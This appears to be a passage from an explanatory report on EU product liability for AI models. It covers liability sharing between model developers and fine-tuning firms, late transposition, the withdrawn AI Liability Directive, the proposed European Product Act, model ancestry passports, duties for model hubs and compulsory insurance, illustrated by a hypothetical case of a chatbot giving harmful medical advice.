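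The developer would reply that a new model file is a replacement, not an update, and that it does not know who has copies of the old one. It could add that, under the broad reading, it would keep control of every model it had published for as long as it stayed in business. The developer's argument is strong for modified copies. If the Dutch firm has fine-tuned the weights, a corrected original does not fix the app until the firm repeats the fine-tuning on the new version.

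The dispute matters only for defects that arise after release. If a model was released with a tendency to encourage people to stop taking medication, the developer has no defence based on timing, because the defect existed at release. Suppose instead that a model published in 2027 correctly recommends a common painkiller, and regulators withdraw the drug in 2029 because it damages the liver. Someone still using the original file follows the model's advice in 2030 and falls ill. If the developer lost control of the model in 2027, it can argue that the model was safe at that time, but if it kept control, it may be liable for not supplying a corrected version.

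The wording favours the injured person where the copy is unmodified and the developer still maintains the model's page and publishes corrections. Applying the same rule to a research company that released one model and never promised any support would be harsh. A court could avoid that result by asking whether the update was "necessary to maintain safety" for a model that was obviously years old. The German bill repeats the test of ability in § 8 without explaining it, so the question remains open.

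### Dividing the €90,000

When several businesses are liable for the same damage, each owes the injured person the full amount, although she can collect it only once. The translator will probably sue the Dutch firm, because it is in the EU and she has a contract with it. If she wins, the firm must pay all €90,000, even if most of the fault lies in the developer's weights. The firm can then seek a contribution from the developer.

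The PLD leaves it to national law to divide liability between businesses. Under § 15 of the German bill, the division depends on the circumstances, above all on how far each business caused the damage. Suppose experts repeat the translator's decisive conversation 1,000 times on each model. The original model advises her to stop taking the tablets 30 times, and the fine-tuned model 90 times. A court might conclude that a third of the risk came from the original weights and order the developer to pay the Dutch firm €30,000. This calculation is easier to justify than a guess, though the law does not prescribe it.

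A contract can change the result. Article 12(2) protects small software makers in particular. A firm that builds another company's software into its product has no right of recourse against that company if:

- the software maker was a small or micro-enterprise when it placed the component on the market, and
- the two businesses agreed in their contract to waive recourse.

Partner and linked companies count towards the size limit, so a tiny subsidiary of a large technology group does not qualify. A start-up that later grows into a large company keeps its protection for components it marketed while it was small. If the Dutch firm had licensed its model from a qualifying start-up in Tallinn and waived recourse, it would bear the full €90,000.

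It is less clear whether larger developers can exclude recourse. They could argue that the directive leaves relations between businesses to national law, and that the German bill's rule on causal shares applies only "unless otherwise provided". A firm that has paid compensation would answer that Article 14 entitles it to recourse, and that the special rule for small makers would be pointless if every developer could obtain the same waiver. The developers' argument is probably stronger, because Article 15 bans contractual limits only on liability to the injured person, but the outcome will depend on each country's contract law. The disclaimers in many open licences raise the same issue.

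In the resale case, a customer of the German firm's branded chatbot suffers the same loss. The firm added only its own logo, so the US developer caused the whole defect. Without a contractual limit, the firm could recover all €90,000 from the developer. If a valid clause caps the developer's liability at the €6,000 the firm paid for access in the previous year, the firm bears the remaining €84,000.

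The customer could also sue the US developer directly, because the PLD treats both businesses as manufacturers of the branded chatbot. The clause does not bind the customer, so the developer would have to pay the full amount. It would have little basis for recovering that money from the German firm, which contributed nothing to the defect, unless their contract contained an indemnity. The final cost to each business can therefore depend on which one the customer sues.

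| Situation | Final cost to the firm that sold the chatbot | Final cost to the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with a third of the risk from the original weights | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Fine-tuning, but the firm cannot collect from the developer | €90,000 | €0 |
| Fine-tuning a small start-up's model, with a waiver | €90,000 | €0 |
| Resale, with no limit in the contract | €0 | €90,000 |
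| Resale, with a valid limit of €6,000 | €84,000 | €6,000 |
| Resale, and the customer sues the developer directly | €0 | €90,000 |

The injured person receives €90,000 in every row, provided that the business she sues can pay.

### When nobody in the EU can pay

If the Dutch firm is a start-up that goes bankrupt before the translator's case ends, she can join the other creditors but may recover only a small part of her loss. Insurance might cover the rest, but the PLD does not require manufacturers to be insured.

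She could sue the Chinese developer next. A German court may accept the case and order the developer to pay, but if the developer has no assets in Europe, she has to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. That could be slow and expensive, and she might not succeed. If the model qualified for the AI Act's open-source exemption, the developer probably has no representative she could sue instead. A direct download usually has no importer either, and a hosting company is probably not a fulfilment service provider.

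The app store that distributed the companion app does not become liable in the Dutch firm's place. Distributors and platforms can become liable only if no primarily liable business in the EU "can be identified", and the translator knows who the Dutch firm is, even though it is bankrupt. She could therefore be worse off than if the manufacturer were anonymous, because a distributor that could not name the manufacturer would have to pay.

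Article 8(5) of the directive allows, but does not require, member states to use or create compensation schemes for people who get nothing because the liable businesses are insolvent or no longer exist. These schemes should preferably not use public money. States could choose to finance one with a levy on companies that sell AI products.

A claim can also fail because it is brought too late. An injured person has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the business responsible. The ten-year limit on claims rises to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

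### Which countries are ready?

According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag passed Germany's new product liability law on 8 October 2026, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reported that the legal affairs committee had issued a recommendation on the government's bill before the vote, so the final wording may differ from the bill in places. The differences cannot be large, because the directive forbids states to give more or less protection than it does, apart from a few listed options.

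Austria is not ready for the 9 December deadline, as it still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. It is unclear how many of the other 25 member states will meet the deadline.

If a state is late in transposing the directive, its old product liability law stays in force, and courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording permits. An Austrian who loses compensation because of the delay might be able to claim it from the state under the Court of Justice's ruling in *Francovich* (1991). A delay in the Netherlands would not affect the translator, because the law of the injured person's home country normally governs a product liability claim if the product was marketed there.

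### Models released before 9 December 2026

The old law still applies to products placed on the market before 9 December 2026, and it may not cover software at all. Even if it does, someone harmed by an older model gets no disclosure under Article 9, none of the new presumptions and no compensation for lost data.

If the Dutch firm launches its app in March 2027 using weights that the Chinese developer published in 2025, the app is still a new product, and the firm is liable under the new law even for defects in the old weights. The developer can argue that only the old law applies to it, because its component was on the market before the cut-off date. The directive does not address this directly, but the argument is plausible if a model is placed on the market once per version, because a component is also a product. The translator might then have to sue two businesses under two different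 laws over the same conversation.

A chatbot that was already running on 8 December can come under the new law later if it is substantially modified. Under recitals 39 and 40, the modified product counts as new from the moment of the modification, even if the change came through an update or the system's continuous learning.

### The AI Liability Directive and other criticisms

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the PLD together with an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI sue for negligence under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, they would also have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

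The proposal would have covered harms that the PLD leaves out. If a chatbot falsely told the translator's clients that she had been convicted of fraud, she might lose her business without becoming ill. She could not claim compensation for that loss under the PLD, and if she sued under ordinary negligence law, she would not have the directive's right to evidence or its presumptions. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed its withdrawal.

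Wagner supports the Commission's withdrawal of the proposal and thinks national negligence law is the right way to protect reputation and privacy. Negligence law may be suited to balancing rights, but it does not solve the problem of proof. If Wagner is also right that a chatbot's medical advice is mere information, many people whose health a chatbot has damaged would also depend on negligence law, without the help that the withdrawn proposal offered.

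Product liability law also doesn't cover damage to property used only for work. Wagner calls it absurd that, after the same accident, the owner of a private car can rely on this law while the owner of a delivery van cannot. Similarly, if a faulty AI agent damaged a family's heating system and a bakery's oven, the family could claim under this law but the bakery could not. Germany could not extend the law to the bakery without risking a breach of the directive.

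Industry objects that the new law already goes too far. The German industry federation BDI (2026) argues that it shifts a balanced system against manufacturers and creates a risk of abusive lawsuits. BDI wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. In DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of commerce call for fair procedures for disclosing evidence.

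Industry's concern about secrets has some basis, because a company's training data and system prompts may be among its most valuable assets, and a competitor could learn from them if they leaked. Wagner proposes an in camera procedure, in which a court examines secret evidence behind closed doors. But Wagner considers most of industry's complaints too late, since companies should have raised them while the EU was negotiating the directive. Germany has to implement the directive and cannot correct it.

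## Which changes to the rules have been proposed?

The current rules can leave authorities and injured people with nobody to pursue when the maker of a dangerous chatbot is outside the EU, has no representative there or has gone bankrupt. The largest reform in preparation, the European Product Act, would make it harder to sell goods in the EU without a responsible business there, but it mainly concerns cheap parcels. Most proposals for AI supply chains come from researchers, while others would extend rules for other goods to AI.

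### The European Product Act

Ashton, in *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, lists three sets of rules that the act would revise:

- the Market Surveillance Regulation
- the New Legislative Framework, two 2008 laws with standard provisions for product legislation, such as rules on the bodies that assess products
- the Standardisation Regulation, which governs how European standards bodies write technical standards

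The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), the Product Liability Directive (PLD) and the AI Act are not on this list. The revision could still affect the GPSR, which relies on Article 4 of the Market Surveillance Regulation to define who can be the responsible person.

The European Commission planned to adopt the proposal in the third quarter of 2026, but Kroet (2026), in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*, later reported a release date of 6 October. It is unclear whether the Commission kept to that date. According to the law firm MAAK, a proposal on standardisation has followed, but that part matters least for determining who is responsible.

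A proposal binds nobody until Parliament and the Council agree on it. The Commission proposed the GPSR in June 2021, and it applied from December 2024. At the same pace, rules proposed in October 2026 would apply from about March 2030.

The known details come from a draft that journalists saw in September. Tanti (2026), in *Online shopping shake-up*, describes these rules:

- If a manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer or authorised representative in the EU must be legally responsible when the product breaks EU rules.
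- Online marketplaces must verify that each product has a digital product passport, an electronic record of its identity and compliance, or another record that identifies the manufacturer.
- A marketplace that learns of an illegal product must remove it and keep it from reappearing. If it fails to do so, it can in some circumstances become legally responsible for the product.
- Importers pay a fee towards the cost of market surveillance, which is lower for bulk goods than for single parcels.

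The draft would also centralise enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes major import overhaul* (2026).

Tanti mentions neither software nor AI. A fee on goods entering the EU would probably raise nothing from downloads, which do not pass through customs. A download usually has no importer, so a foreign developer would still have to appoint a representative. The draft as reported doesn't explain what happens if the developer refuses. The marketplace rules could help with app stores if the act's definition of a product includes software.

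The focus on parcels is understandable. Ashton reports that 5.8 billion low-value shipments entered the EU in 2025, up from 1.4 billion in 2022. In 2025, authorities checked toys and small electronics from four large marketplaces and found that 55% broke the rules. Laboratories found that 84% of the products they tested were dangerous. There are no comparable figures for chatbots.

### What consumer groups, industry and governments want

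Agustín Reyna, director general of the consumer organisation BEUC, wrote in The European Files' *A Circular Economy Act that delivers for European consumers* (2026) that there must always be an identifiable responsible entity in the EU, and that the marketplace should bear ultimate responsibility if no other business accepts it. Reyna was discussing a different planned law and named Shein and Temu as examples, but BEUC and 87 other organisations made a similar demand for the Product Act in their *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* (2026).

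For AI, BEUC's rule would matter most in app stores. If a developer in Singapore sold a companion app through a store without having a representative in the EU, the store would be responsible for it. At present, the store owes an injured user compensation only if, among other things, it appeared to be the supplier. The rule would not affect a developer that sells a browser-based chatbot on its own website, because no marketplace is involved.

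Some industry groups agree with BEUC about platforms. Toy Industries of Europe complains in its *Joint letter on EPA and platforms* (2026) that the law treats platforms only as intermediaries, so authorities depend on notices sent after the event. The Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS, 2026) wants a responsible person to be mandatory for marketplaces and for sellers outside the EU.

Orgalim, which represents technology industries such as machinery and electronics, puts less emphasis on new duties. Boledi (2026), who works on its internal market policy, attributes the problem to how the rules interact and how authorities enforce them, which fits the conflict between the AI Act and the GPSR over ordinary chatbots. According to Ashton, Orgalim and the employers' federation BusinessEurope both support an EU market surveillance authority, as long as it does not take over all the work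 of national authorities. Orgalim also wants the definition of a product presenting a risk to include economic harm. Its concern is unfair competition, but a broadly worded definition might also cover a chatbot whose investment tips cost users their savings, a harm that neither the GPSR nor the PLD covers today.

In July 2025, Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether the EU needs such an authority. France called for an EU authority in December 2025. In an October 2025 resolution, Parliament wrote that digital passports should replace manufacturers' declarations that their products comply.

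Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden made the proposal most relevant to AI in their *Non-paper of FI, NL, PT, SE on the upcoming European Product Act* (2026). They don't mention AI models, but they ask for rules on products that someone modifies after sale, including products with a software component. They say these rules should specify which parts of a modified product need a new assessment. For a fine-tuned model, the rules would have to define a "part" by the model's behaviour.

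The four governments also want the Commission to examine whether Article 4 of the Market Surveillance Regulation should cover every product category under that regulation. This could close a serious gap, because on a literal reading of the GPSR, no law requires a responsible person for an ordinary browser-based chatbot. If Article 4 covered all AI systems under the AI Act, such a chatbot would need an operator in the EU however courts read the GPSR. Adding the AI Act to the laws listed in Article 4 would have the same effect. But a foreign company would then need a representative even for a harmless spam filter, so legislators might limit the rule to AI systems for consumers. The rule would probably not cover model weights on their own.

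The four governments also suggest a register of authorised representatives, which would let a reseller check whether its supplier has one. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, wants a public database too, along with minimum quality standards for representatives. Those standards would help where a small agency cannot judge a developer's safety tests.

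On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed revising its rules on consumer law enforcement, separately from the Product Act. Companies outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU to cooperate with authorities, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). A foreign companion app might then have a contact in the EU even if a court ruled that the app was not a product. But the contact would deal with matters such as subscription traps and manipulative design, and would not necessarily have the app's risk analysis.

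### Dividing the work between developer and modifier

None of these proposals would give a company that fine-tunes a model the right to see the developer's safety tests. The company knows what it changed but little else about the model, and the developer doesn't know what others will do with it.

Hacker and Holweg, who also proposed a test for when a modifier becomes a provider, would close this gap with "federated compliance", in which the developer and the modifier jointly test the original and modified models. They also recommend a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, and the use of failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a product can fail and the consequences of each. Small firms would have simpler compliance procedures but the same liability as others.

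In the fine-tuning case, the Chinese developer could publish 5,000 safety questions along with its model's answers. The Dutch firm would put the same questions to its companion app and add its own, for example about users who want to stop seeing their friends. The computation is cheap. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so with 500 tokens for each question and answer, a run on the 70-billion-parameter model would take

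2 × 70 billion × 2.5 million ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or about 8% of the computation the firm used for fine-tuning. People who write good questions and judge the answers cost far more.

An open developer could publish its tests once, with the weights, for each modifier to run independently, so it would not have to work jointly with thousands of strangers. Large developers already test their models before release, so the extra work would mainly be preparing the material for others. A three-person research group would find this harder and could publish a shorter set of tests.

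A modifier can train its model to pass published questions, so the AI Office could keep some questions secret and run them itself when it suspects a problem. The developer and the modifier could also each blame the other's share of the work. The Dutch firm should therefore remain fully responsible to consumers and authorities for its app, whatever the developer has contributed.

### A passport that records a model's ancestry

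Uploaders often don't state which model theirs was derived from, so authorities cannot reliably find the models derived from a defective one. A digital product passport, which Ashton compares to an ID card for an object, could record this information. The first mandatory passports, for certain batteries, are due on 18 February 2027.

The Ecodesign Regulation, the 2024 law that introduced the passports, covers only physical goods. But the four governments want a uniform passport for all products, including those without their own harmonisation law. If the Product Act adopted the GPSR's definition of a product as "any item", that could include software.

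For the Dutch firm's companion app, the passport might contain the following entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| This version | The app's version name and the hash of its weights |
| Parent | The Chinese developer's model and the hash of its file |
| Change | Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of conversation |
| Responsible business | The Dutch firm's name and addresses |
| Safety | Differences from the parent in the shared tests, and current warnings |

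If the original model turned out to recommend dangerous doses of a painkiller, an authority could search a central register for its hash and find every registered product made directly from that file. It could then search for the hashes of those products to find the products made from them. The register could also send a warning to each of the businesses.

This would add little work for open developers, because the software that fine-tunes a model already knows which file it has loaded and could fill in the parent automatically. The passport should not become a condition for hobbyists to publish a model, since they have no duties under the GPSR. Instead, the rules could require a company that builds on a hobbyist's file to record the file's address and hash. That would also close the gap in the GPSR's supply records.

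A passport cannot stop a dishonest company from leaving out the parent model or naming the wrong one, but it would make the omission a breach that an authority can punish. Tests that compare two models' unusual mistakes, such as the one Zhang and colleagues developed, could show authorities which declarations to investigate. A company might also have a legitimate reason for not telling competitors which model it uses. Ecodesign passports already allow different levels of access for different users, so the parent's name could be visible only to authorities.

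### Duties for model hubs

Under the GPSR, authorities can order a marketplace to remove a dangerous model, but a hub that offers only free downloads probably isn't a marketplace because it makes no sales. The smallest change would extend the definition of a marketplace to cover "sale or free supply". But the definition would still refer to traders, so a hub could keep a hobbyist's dangerous model online. To cover those models too, legislators would have to let authorities order hubs to remove any dangerous model that consumers are likely to use, whoever uploaded it.

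Obeying such orders would take a hub little effort, and most open developers would never notice. As a second step, hubs could show the developer's representative and the parent model on each model's page, and pass safety warnings on to users who have left contact details.

The four governments go further and suggest that platforms ensure products comply before listing them. This would be very expensive for hubs. Even at ten minutes per model, checking Hugging Face's two million public models would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for some 200 people. It would also delay every upload, including students' uploads. An automatic check that a trader has filled in the required fields is more realistic, although The Brussels Times reported that 42% of the shopping listings in the 2026 sweep lacked such details.

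The draft Product Act's rule against removed products reappearing would be hard for hubs to follow. Shopping platforms already struggle to prevent this. Ashton notes that in the 2025 sweep, products reappeared in six cases after a very large platform had removed them. A hub could reasonably be required to block exact copies and declared descendants, but a duty to recognise every compressed or disguised variant would come close to the general monitoring that the Digital Services Act forbids.

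Critics can argue that stricter hubs would only drive people elsewhere. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for hate speech, but copies remained available on other sites. The argument is strong for people determined to get a particular model, but weaker for ordinary users and businesses, who mostly take what a well-known hub offers.

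### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance could help an injured person whose only reachable defendant is bankrupt, whereas better records and faster removals would not. In 2017 Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for people whom no insurance covered. In 2020 it called for operators of high-risk AI systems to have liability insurance, and proposed limiting their strict liability for death and injury to €2 million. An ordinary companion app would probably not have counted as high-risk.

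Suppose the Dutch firm's app has 200,000 subscribers, and each year two of them win claims like the Cologne translator's, for €90,000 each. Covering these claims would cost €180,000 a year, or 90 cents per subscriber, plus the insurer's own costs. The insurer would still pay if the firm went bankrupt.

Insurers' main worry is that AI products can harm many people at once. If one bad update injured 1,000 subscribers as severely as the translator, the claims would total €90 million, or 500 years of expected claims. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If no insurer offered cover, compulsory insurance would in effect ban selling the product.

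Capping liability, as Parliament proposed in 2020, would now conflict with the PLD, which allows no such cap. It would also be harsh on victims, since 1,000 people sharing €2 million would get €2,000 each. A member state could instead cap the amount insurance must cover, leave the company liable for the rest, and let a fund pay when the company cannot.

EU law already requires each member state to have a similar body for cars, which compensates the victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles. An AI fund could pay the translator if the Dutch firm were insolvent, and then try to recover the money from the Chinese developer. Careful companies might object to paying for careless ones, but the fund could partly address this by recovering what it can and charging more to companies whose products had caused earlier claims.

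If open developers had to insure their models, an insurer would want to know how many people use a model and for what. A developer that offers anonymous downloads cannot know this, so small developers might stop publishing weights. The duty to insure should therefore apply to the business that sells the finished consumer product, whose insurer can ask which model it uses and how the business tested it. A levy on revenue from AI products in the EU would cost nothing for a developer with no revenue there, while a fixed charge for every published model would fall hardest on the smallest developers.

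A fund could also compensate someone harmed by running a hobbyist's model at home. The PLD does not apply to the hobbyist's free software, so a member state that wanted to compensate the victim would have to do so under its own law and explain why companies that sell AI products should pay for harm caused by someone else's free model.
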